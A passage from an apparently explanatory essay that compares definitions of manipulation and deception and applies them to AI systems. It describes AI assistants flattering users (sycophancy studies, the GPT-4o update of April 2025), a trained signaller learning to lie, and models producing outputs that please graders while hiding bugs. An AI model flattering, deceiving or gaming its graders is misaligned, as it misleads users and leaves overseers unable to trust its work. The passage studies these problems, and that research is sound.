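| Baseline test | The target ends up further than a set tolerance from where they would otherwise have been | The target's state, the baseline, a distance measure and a tolerance |
| Incentive, intent and covertness combined | The system acts as if pursuing an incentive to change the target, intentionally and covertly | The system's incentives, the reasons for its policy and what the target is aware of |
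| Benefit plus one of three causes | The target's response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure | The system's objective and the cause of the response |
| Hidden-influence test | The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it | What the target knows or could easily find out, and which part of the influence must be hidden |
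| Bypassing test | The influence does not pass through the target's rational deliberation | How the influence worked in the target's mind |
| Mistake test | The influence works by inducing a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, or a choice against the target's own judgement | Standards for those states, whose standards they are, and the target's own judgement |
| Pressure test | Non-compliance brings a cost, and the cost falls short of coercion | The cost the target expects and how hard it is to resist |
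| Indifference test | The influence aims at a goal, and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method | Why the influencer chose this method over others |

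## Where deception and manipulation come apart

Deception is easier to define than manipulation. The traditional account defines it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you do not hold yourself. If all manipulation were deception, or all deception manipulation, this simpler definition could replace much of the longer definitions of manipulation. To test whether either is true, we need to look for cases of each without the other.

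### Deception in a causal game

A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several decision-makers, each with its own reward. Ward and three other colleagues defined deception for such games, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition in a form short enough to check by hand. A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

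1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false; and
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

Intention means roughly what it meant for Alice and her plants. The signaller intends a decision if it would not mind following a different policy were that decision certain anyway. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. A man who takes an umbrella because he expects rain meets both conditions, but one who takes an umbrella every day meets only the first, so taking it doesn't show that he expects rain.

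The same three conditions apply to an assistant that praises bad work or a system that misleads its grader, but a war game shows more clearly how they work. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which, but the target, meaning the player who may be deceived, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this move before deciding whether to attack.

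The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for making its preferred move, which is to defend if it is strong and retreat if it is weak. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Nine in ten defenders are strong, so the target earns 0.9 on average by leaving a defender alone and would earn 0.1 by attacking. A strong signaller earns 3 by defending, which is the most it can get.

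| Weak signaller's move | Reward if the target attacks only after a retreat | Reward if the target is certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

Given the target's actual policy, a weak signaller gets a payoff of 2 from defending and 1 from retreating. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would get 2 from defending and 3 from retreating. It therefore defends to prevent an attack, which means it intends the target not to attack.

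Ward and colleagues' inequality gives the same result for the policy as a whole. Always defending earns $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$ on average, while the honest policy of retreating when weak earns $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$. If the attack were prevented anyway, the honest policy would earn 3. Since $2.9 \leq 3$ but $2.9 > 2.8$, the signaller has sufficient reason to prefer its policy only because that policy prevents the attack.

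When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The target holds back, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, so all three conditions hold. Oddly, the signaller doesn't count as believing that it is weak either, because it would have defended whatever it had observed. The third condition still holds, since it requires only that the signaller lack the false belief.

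If the signaller is strong instead, both sides behave as before, but the target's belief is true. The strong signaller would defend even if the target were certain not to attack, because defending would give it 3 and retreating 2, so it does not intend to prevent an attack. The results of the deception and intent tests therefore change. The result of the incentive test stays the same, because a strong signaller would still lose 2 if the target reacted as it does to a retreat.

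The weak signaller may not deceive anyone, although the formal result classifies it as deceptive. The target knows that weak signallers defend too, and it correctly gives strength a probability of 0.9 both before and after it sees the move. Because the definition ignores degrees of belief, it still counts the target as having a false belief one time in ten. Some philosophers would say that the signaller only keeps the target ignorant. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, quotes James Mahon's view that preventing someone from acquiring a true belief leaves them ignorant but does not deceive them.

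The formal verdict depends on comparing the signaller with an honest one, whose retreat would have revealed its weakness. The baseline test also depends on which comparison is chosen. The weak signaller has not changed the target's probabilities relative to no signal, but it has raised the target's probability that it is strong from 0 to 0.9 relative to an honest signal.

### Misleading people with the truth

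The signaller in the war game says nothing false because it makes no statements. People can also mislead each other using only true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. If the stories lead you to believe that your flight is dangerous, and the speaker does not believe it is, the speaker has deceived you. The example therefore shows that manipulation does not require false statements, but it still involves deception.

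To get manipulation without deception, we have to change what happens in the listener's mind. Suppose you know the accident statistics and still think the flight is safe, but the stories frighten you so much that you stay at home. You have no false belief, so on the traditional account nobody has deceived you. The mistake test covers this version as well as the first, because your fear is out of proportion to the danger and you act against your own judgement.

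You stay off the plane, as you would have if you had observed that it was unsafe. If proof that it was safe would have got you on board, then under the behavioural account of belief you count as believing that it was unsafe, even if you sincerely deny it. Fear can therefore count as a false belief under the formal definition of deception.

Someone can also select true evidence in order to lead you to a true conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason to be wary of her strong pro-choice position. She accepts the facts but thinks that they would lead him to the wrong conclusion, so she does not mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", which has five conditions:

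1. A wants to persuade B of a thesis.
2. A believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. A knows some true information that B might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. A deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead B.
5. B has no compelling reason to expect A to leave it out.

Anna does not deceive Bob about abortion, because she believes what she tells him, but she may well deceive him about the discussion. Breakey points out that people trying to persuade us usually present their case as thorough. If Bob assumes that Anna has mentioned everything she knows that he would want to consider, he is wrong, and her method depends on him not realising it. The verdict therefore depends on which proposition we substitute for $\phi$.

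Changing the fifth condition shows how much this second belief matters. Lawyers also leave out evidence that a jury would find relevant, such as a defendant's past misconduct. But courts tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence, so jurors don't assume they have heard everything. Because jurors lack this false belief, Breakey does not count the omission as rational manipulation.

But a false belief alone doesn't make the omission manipulative. Suppose Anna leaves out the same facts only because she wants a good discussion and considers them a distraction. Bob may still think he has heard everything, but Anna is no longer trying to win him over, and Breakey thinks it would be inappropriate to accuse her of manipulation.

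Noggle's 1996 theory classifies even the original Anna as innocent if we consider only Bob's belief about abortion, because she is leading him towards what she thinks is right. It classifies her as a manipulator only if we consider his belief about the discussion.

### When the target reasons well

Anna gives Bob good arguments, and he may reason well from what he hears. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, uses cases like this to argue against the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason. In his Election case, Jones is running for US President and needs the support of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture when arguing for his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible.

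Jones's plan depends on the voters' ability to reason. They hear the quotations, infer that he is like them, and take this as a reason to vote for him. The bypassing test, read literally, therefore gives a false negative.

But the voters falsely believe that Jones shares their faith. Jones does not believe this, and he would presumably stop quoting the Bible if he were certain of their votes. He deceives them under the formal definition, even if he never says that he believes in God. The case is a good objection to the bypassing test, but not to the idea that manipulation requires deception.

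Suppose instead that Jones is devout but quotes Scripture for the same electoral reason. The voters' belief is now true, so his conduct no longer meets the deception test. It still meets the indifference test, because he chose the quotations to win votes and would have chosen something else if it had worked better.

Gorin's Trust Me case is harder. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then. He has to leave the country just before the two months are up, so he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks this person was manipulating you all along, although everything he told you was true and you had good reason to trust him.

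In Trust Me, whether you had a false belief depends on what you believed when you trusted the speaker. You were right, though only by luck, if you believed he would not lie to you, but wrong if you believed he was advising you because he cared about you. Most people who trust a friend believe both. The false belief is therefore about the speaker's motives, as it often is when someone manipulates us with the truth. Whether hiding a motive is enough for deception is a separate question.

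### Bluffs, surprise parties and small lies

A poker bluff may be deception without manipulation. It has the same structure as the war game. A player with a weak hand raises to make an opponent fold, and the opponent believes the hand is strong while the bluffer does not. A causal diagram does not show whether the players agreed to the rules, so the formal definition classifies the bluff and the war game the same way.

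A surprise party is similar. Maya's friends invite her to a quiet dinner when they have actually planned a party for her, so they intentionally give her a false belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery in games is manipulation that isn't wrong at all. Anyone who would rather not call it manipulation needs to add a condition to the definition. One candidate is Breakey's requirement that the target have no compelling reason to expect the influence. Another comes from Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), which asks whether an influence is both deceptive and contrary to the target's "putative will", meaning what we can presume the target wants. A third candidate is a requirement that the influence cause harm.

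| Condition added to deception | Agreed bluff | Surprise party | Party for someone who hates surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target had no compelling reason to expect it | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| It is contrary to the target's presumed will | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| It leaves the target worse off | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

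The expectation condition excludes the bluff, because poker players know that people bluff, but it does not exclude the surprise party, which works only if Maya does not expect it. The harm condition excludes a party she enjoys but not a bluff that costs someone money. Goodin's condition excludes both, provided that the wish we consider for the bluff is the opponent's wish to play a game in which people bluff, rather than the wish not to lose this hand. The last two columns differ only in Maya's tastes, which is enough to change the verdict under Goodin's condition.

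However, Goodin's condition excludes too much in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The encyclopedia says it is plausible that a non-manipulative method would have been better. But if Irving's method is deception, Goodin's condition does not classify it as manipulative, because it supports what Tonya wants on reflection.

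Many philosophers hold that deception is possible only where "truth is warranted", meaning roughly that people are entitled to rely on what others tell them. On that view a bluff is not deception, so it can't be an example of deception without manipulation. The surprise party can still be one, since we normally rely on what our friends say about dinner.

One of Cohen's examples is Larry, a liar who makes up beautiful stories whenever anyone asks him a question and doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen counts this as deception, because Larry knowingly tells believable falsehoods to people who expect the truth, but not as manipulation, because he doesn't intend to influence anyone. The formal definition of deception, however, also requires an intended effect. Larry would tell the same stories whatever his listeners did, so by that definition he isn't deceiving them either.

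In Cohen's other example, the lie has an intended effect. Smith is waiting to cross the street when a passer-by asks whether it leads to the market. He knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks that Smith deceives the passer-by without manipulating him. Manipulating someone requires paying attention to them and working out how their mind will respond, which a flat lie doesn't require.

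Smith is a manipulator under the mistake test because he deliberately induces a false belief. Cohen concedes that his argument is not decisive. It's hard to see why an influence should stop being manipulative just because it took no effort. The contrast is more useful for Jones, who had to predict what voters would infer in order to mislead them by quoting Scripture. His suggestion is therefore a clearer example of deceptive manipulation than an outright lie would have been.

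### Which concept contains which

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and so does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Carroll and colleagues' reason is that manipulation need not involve false beliefs. This shows that some manipulation is not deception, but not that all deception is manipulation, which their view requires. The mistake test could supply the missing step, since it covers anyone who deliberately causes a false belief, but it would then also classify Smith and Maya's friends as manipulators.

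Goodin's test makes deception necessary for manipulation, but an example from Anne Barnhill counts against this. A couple are discussing whether to go camping, and one of them calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent sees what has happened and agrees to go, because disappointing the children would be worse. Open pressure of this kind can work without giving anyone a false belief.

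Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project false intentions. He regards this as deception, so his view is similar to Goodin's. He classifies apparent exceptions, in which the intention is plain, as coercion. Cohen replies with the example of drug companies that send very attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, but the visits still influence what they prescribe, and it would be absurd to call this coercion.

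Cohen also denies that hiding an intention is always deceptive. A stroke has left Nicole's neighbour Isaac with a minor disability that makes him feel worthless. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one, but remembers that he was proud of his carpentry and asks him for help instead. Isaac assumes that she came for help, but her real aim is to help him. Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception, because neighbours have no obligation to announce their motives.

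That verdict depends on the condition about warranted truth. Nicole intentionally gave Isaac a false belief, so on the traditional account she deceived him, even if she meant well. The same condition might excuse the adviser in Trust Me, but we would have to decide whether someone who gives you honest advice also owes you the truth about why they gave it.

*Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) distinguishes the two by how a false belief arises. Deception gives false information to a person whose judgement is working normally, while manipulation makes the judgement itself work badly. For example, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers wrongly come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Cohen says that the company has manipulated the buyers but not deceived them, because a colour is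 neither true nor false and a pill has to have one.

This is deception under the formal definition because the company chose the colour to get people to buy the pills, and the buyers falsely believe that the pills are stronger, while the company does not believe this. Cohen would call it deception if the packet also said "stronger than the orange ones", but not without those words, which make no difference under the formal definition.

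Cohen counts a false suggestion as a falsehood even if the words are literally true, so Jones's quotations can still be deceptive. The difficult cases are those in which the speaker suggests nothing false. One shop says that paying by credit card costs 3 per cent extra. The shop next door gives the same information but calls it a discount for cash, and customers wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that if we called the second notice deceptive, we would have to call the first one deceptive too.

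That argument is not conclusive, because the traditional account also depends on intentions. Even if the two notices contain the same information, only the second shopkeeper chose the wording to cause a false belief.

Vladimir Krstić rejects Cohen's distinction and defends the traditional view that intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception. Krstić and Chantelle Saville had argued earlier that manipulation can use a victim's reasoning without interfering with it. They regard deception as intentional covert manipulation. The Election case supports them against a strict division between deception and manipulation. The voters reason competently from misleading evidence, so a strict division would make Jones a deceiver but not a manipulator.

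In 2018 Cohen was inclined to treat deception as a distinct subset of manipulation, but by 2023 he had concluded that the two concepts overlap only partly. The camping case is good evidence of manipulation without deception, because the parent who agrees to go has no false belief. Deception without manipulation is harder to establish. Larry may not be deceiving anyone in the relevant sense, Smith may be manipulating the passer-by, and the surprise party qualifies only if we add a condition such as Goodin's.

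### What happens in training

The choice between these definitions matters in practice when engineers use one to train a system. Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception. One is a version of the path-specific objectives that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed. It removes the path from the signaller's move to the target's decision during training, so the signaller learns as though it could not influence the target.

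The other method, called shielding, checks specifically for deception. It starts with a policy known to be safe. When training produces a better-performing policy, a program tests it in every possible setting against the three conditions for deception. The signaller adopts the new policy only if it passes, and later policies are then compared with that one.

Both methods made the signaller honest in the war game. Without either method, it learned to defend whether it was strong or weak. With the path removed, only the 1 point for its preferred move could affect what it learned, so it retreated when weak. Shielding led to the same policy.

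The methods gave different results in a second game. The signaller sees a number, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and reports one of these numbers to the target. The target then bets on the true number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can gain more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to lie in those rounds and tell the truth in the rest. The target still does best to follow the reports, because they are right 90 per cent of the time and guessing would be right only a third of the time.

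With the path removed, the signaller learned neither to lie nor to tell the truth. It could earn a reward only by influencing the target's bet, so once training ignored that influence, every policy was equally good. Its reports gave the target no useful information. With shielding, the signaller learned to report the correct number every time.

Removing the path treats all influence as the problem, as the incentive test does with the tutor. Sahbane and colleagues point out that a system unable to influence people cannot teach, persuade or coordinate with them. Shielding avoids this because its check distinguishes an honest report from a deceptive one.

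They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one round, the target's policy is fixed, and the best policies can be worked out without training. Shielding also needs an initial safe policy, and testing every setting could become impractical in a larger problem. Even a perfect check for deception would not catch all manipulation. A system that got its way as the parent did with the camping trip would pass, because its target would have no false belief.

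## Flattery by AI assistants

A user asks an AI assistant for its opinion of an essay they wrote, and the assistant praises the essay. Noggle's 2025 book lists flattery as an ordinary form of manipulation, alongside nagging and emotional blackmail. Whether this praise is manipulative depends on the details, so we separate four versions of the case.

1. Contradicted praise: the assistant calls the essay excellent but treats it as mediocre elsewhere, for example by leaving it off a competition shortlist.
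2. Inflated praise: the assistant treats the essay as good but calls it brilliant.
3. Selective praise: the assistant truthfully praises the vivid opening and leaves out that the main argument fails.
4. Warm, accurate praise: the assistant praises the opening and explains kindly that the main argument fails.

AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for flattery of this kind, and also for undue agreement with what a user believes.

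### One essay, two authors

Suppose the assistant scores the essay 8 out of 10 when the user claims to have written it, and 5 when the user says a stranger did. The text is the same both times, so the score depends on who the user says wrote it, and at least one score is wrong.

Comparing feedback when the user claims authorship with feedback when the user denies it doesn't show whether the assistant is flattering authors or being harsh about strangers' work. A third run, in which the user says nothing about authorship, would help. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) makes this comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, using arguments, mathematical work and poems. Adding "I wrote" made the feedback more positive in 79.5 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Adding "I did not write" made it more positive in 45.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent we would expect if the statement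 made no difference. Most of the gap between the two therefore came from flattering authors. Adding "I really like" had a larger effect than either, making the feedback more positive in 94.7 per cent. These figures measure how often the feedback changed, not by how much.

The gap also doesn't show why the assistant gave the essay an 8 or whether the user believes the score. A user who thinks the essay deserves a 5 may ignore it.

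### Where the tests split

To tell whether an assistant flatters in order to please, we need to know what it gains. Suppose its reward is the user's rating out of 10, plus 1 if the score it gives the user's essay is accurate. The essay deserves a 5. The user rates the assistant 9 if it scores the essay 8, and 6 if it scores the essay 5, so flattery earns 9 and honesty earns 7. If the user would give a 9 either way, honesty would earn 10. The assistant therefore flatters only because flattery pleases the user, which meets the intent test.

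In a variant of this case, a second assistant gives the same two scores, but its reward doesn't depend on the user's reaction. It learned to score this way from human writing, in which people are more polite when they address an author than when they discuss one. This assistant meets neither the intent test nor the incentive test, although its answers are identical to the first assistant's.

The assistants are hard to tell apart from the outside, because telling one that the user is already delighted may also imply that the essay is good. We could instead tell it that the user will never see the score. A drop to 5 would then suggest that the assistant had been trying to please, but people also speak more frankly when the author is absent, and an assistant that imitates people might have learned to do the same.

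The deception test depends on how the praise produces the high rating. If the user is pleased because they believe the essay is good, the assistant has a reason to cause that belief. But the user might enjoy the compliment itself and give a 9 even if they knew the essay was weak. The false belief is then a side effect, like the pupil's fondness for the cartoon owl, and the assistant intends to please the user but not to deceive them. This holds even if the belief leads the user to send the essay to a magazine, because the assistant gains nothing from the submission.

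The table assumes that the assistant's reward includes the user's rating and that belief in the praise is what pleases the user.

| Version | Deception test | Intent test | Mistake test | Indifference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted praise | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Inflated praise | Met if the user takes "brilliant" literally | Met | Met if the user becomes prouder or more confident than the essay warrants | Met |
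| Selective praise | Met if the user infers that nothing important is wrong | Met | Met | Met |
| Warm, accurate praise | Not met | Met if the assistant is warm in order to get a better rating | Not met | Met if the warmth was chosen for the rating |

The mistake test and the deception test can classify selective praise differently. If a user asks only which part of their draft worked best, the assistant might praise the opening and not mention that the argument fails. The user may not infer anything about the rest of the draft, in which case they have no false belief and the deception test isn't met. But the assistant has still drawn their attention to the opening when the failed argument matters more, and the mistake test counts misdirected attention as a mistake.

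Warm, accurate praise is a likely false positive for the intent and indifference tests. Both tests classify an assistant as manipulative if it learned to be kind because kindness gets better ratings, even though a good editor might have written the same reply. If the assistant is warm because writers understand criticism better when it is kind, the indifference test no longer classifies it as manipulative. The mistake test classifies neither case as manipulative, because the user's beliefs and feelings fit the essay.

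The polite imitator, whose reward does not depend on the user, fails the intent test. It probably meets the indifference test, because the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why it gives authors an 8. Noggle's 1996 theory excludes the imitator because it is not trying to lead anyone astray, but the 2025 account seems to include it.

### What researchers call sycophancy

Dictionaries usually define a sycophant as someone who praises the powerful insincerely for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped motive from the definition because they can rarely observe it. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they describe along two dimensions. A reply can be sycophantic towards the user's position, such as a factual claim or an opinion, or towards the user as a person, meaning their traits or emotions. It can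 also be explicit, as in open agreement or praise, or implicit, as in framing, omission or tone. Forty-four of the papers studied explicit agreement with checkable claims, and only one studied implicit deference to a user's traits.

They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct answer after the user objects. Explicit and implicit sycophancy towards the user's position received similar average ratings (1.13 and 1.20), but sycophancy towards the person averaged 1.15 when explicit and 0.14 when implicit. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone or avoidance of criticism scored 0.21.

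The experts would therefore probably call contradicted and inflated praise sycophantic but be unsure about selective praise, which the mistake test classifies as manipulative. They also disagreed a lot in their individual ratings, which the averages don't show. Although 94.3 per cent of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

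Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to measure inflated praise. They compare the praise in a reply, $P$, with the praise that the situation warrants, $W$:

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1(V - E)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ is the quality we expect from that user. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, so warranted praise rises as users exceed expectations, then levels off. The researchers fit $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to human judgements. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, their process and the result, then combine the three.

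Under this formula, praise can legitimately depend partly on who the user is. A child who adds 5 and 5 correctly deserves praise that would be absurd for a mathematics professor. In the essay pair, however, the user has said nothing about their ability and asked how good the essay is, so expectations can't justify the gap.

By this measure, 12.0 per cent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 29.0 per cent for Qwen3 30B and 32.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude's was 0.3 per cent on chemistry questions and 41.9 per cent on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key to check the praise against. But people disagree about how much praise is too much. Two experienced educators who labelled replies for the study agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0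 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and less with the researchers (0.45). The mistake test has the same problem, because it also needs a standard for how proud someone should be of their essay.

Some measures of sycophancy may wrongly count warmth as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to be more receptive, with instructions to begin by showing that the writer had listened. Measures of social sycophancy then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. They would probably flag warm, accurate praise too.

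Some proposed laws define sycophancy by its effects instead. Ye and colleagues cite a California bill, SB 1119, under which a reply is excessively sycophantic if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". To apply that definition, we need evidence about what flattery does to people.

### What flattery does to people

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

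In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

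| Change with the supportive AI, on a 7-point scale | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. About 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the supportive one.

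These are large effects for a single exchange, but they compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The mistake test is also hard to apply to the live experiment because nobody had independently judged those conflicts, and some participants who felt more in the right may have been right.

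Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them less willing to take that person's perspective, than the neutral AI did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking yourself in the right, but it suggests that the results depend on what the sycophantic AI is compared with.

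Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI conversations. By the end, those with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The statistical analysis suggests that the sycophantic AI had come close to making them feel as well understood as their friends and family did. The effect is small and the measure was exploratory, but none of the four tests in the essay table checks for this kind of harm, because it doesn't depend on any particular compliment being false.

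The baseline test requires a comparison with people who had no AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to their decision. The ordinary AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that it would push them further apart.

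This is probably because slanted advice still contains information. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary AI made people more accurate. The more sycophantic AI brought people together less than the ordinary AI did, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chat.

As with the tutor, the baseline test would classify useful advice as manipulation if the baseline were no help and the tolerance were strict. A baseline of equally informative but balanced advice would isolate the effect of the slant, but we would have to specify what balanced advice would have been.

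The evidence of harm is even weaker for feedback on writing. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, get feedback from an AI and revise. The AI was either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to be accurate, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic. The emails improved slightly on average, and their final quality did not differ detectably between the groups. But they were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and an ignored fault could matter more in a longer essay.

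### Flattery the user sees through or asks for

People recognise flattery when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. People may not notice flattery when no one asks. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

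If people can notice flattery just by asking a direct question, they could easily become aware of it. Flattery then does not meet the hidden-influence test, even for a user who never thinks to ask. The mistake test still applies to that user, because they believe the praise.

Suppose the essay's author knows that the assistant adds 3 points when it rates an essay for its author. When it gives the essay an 8, they subtract 3 and conclude that the essay is a 5. They have not been deceived, and nothing is hidden from them. But Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers affected people's feelings even when they recognised it as insincere. If the essay's author still feels prouder than a 5 warrants, the mistake test classifies the praise as manipulation and the hidden-influence test does not.

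Conlon and Schwardmann think users do make this kind of correction. In their model, flattery that people fully expect has no effect on their decisions, but flattery beyond what they expect does. An author who subtracts 3 from a score the assistant has raised by 5 is still misled by 2 points. This fits their finding that the more sycophantic AI reduced the benefit of advice, and that less frequent AI users benefited less.

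A user can also ask for flattery: "Tell me it's wonderful. I'm reading it aloud tomorrow and I need courage." The influence is open, and the user doesn't have to believe the praise. The result of the mistake test depends on whether the user's courage is judged against the essay or the reading. It is more than the essay deserves but may be exactly what the reading requires. Goodin's condition, that the influence must go against what the target presumably wants, excludes this case either way.

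Suppose a user chose a "supportive" personality in an AI assistant's settings months ago, and today wants to know whether their essay is ready for a publisher. That choice doesn't excuse false praise, because the user asked for encouragement in general but presumably not for a false answer to this question.

### Whether people prefer the flatterer

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were 13 per cent more willing to use the supportive AI again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

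People don't seem to want ever more flattery, however. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain had another 200 people discuss policy questions with an AI. Participants rated the accurate assistant lowest for respect and satisfaction, but they rated the openly sycophantic assistants no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic. The accurate assistant may have sounded colder, so the ratings don't show whether people disliked its disagreement or its tone.

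People usually like a successful flatterer, so an influence can be manipulative even if people like it. This also explains how a company can release a flattering model by accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

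According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

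The ratings let the model earn reward by pleasing users. This is the kind of incentive that the incentive test is meant to detect, and we couldn't establish it from the two essay scores. The ratings don't settle the intent test, which depends on whether the model would still have flattered users if it had gained nothing from their approval. It might have, since OpenAI thinks that several changes may have contributed. The original model and one retrained without the ratings, but with every other change in place, would be a better matched pair than the two essay scores.

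Conlon and Schwardmann later sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

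## Outputs that please the person who grades them

In much of AI training, one person grades an output and another lives with its consequences, whereas a user who rates an assistant's flattery does both. A company pays graders to judge a model's answers and trains the model on their verdicts. Suppose the model learns to write programs that look right but contain a bug. A grader approves one, and months later somebody else runs it and loses their data. The target is the grader, whose judgement the program influenced, but the harm falls on someone who took no part in the grading.

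### How a rating becomes a reward

The standard way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe its steps in *Alignment Tampering*.

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
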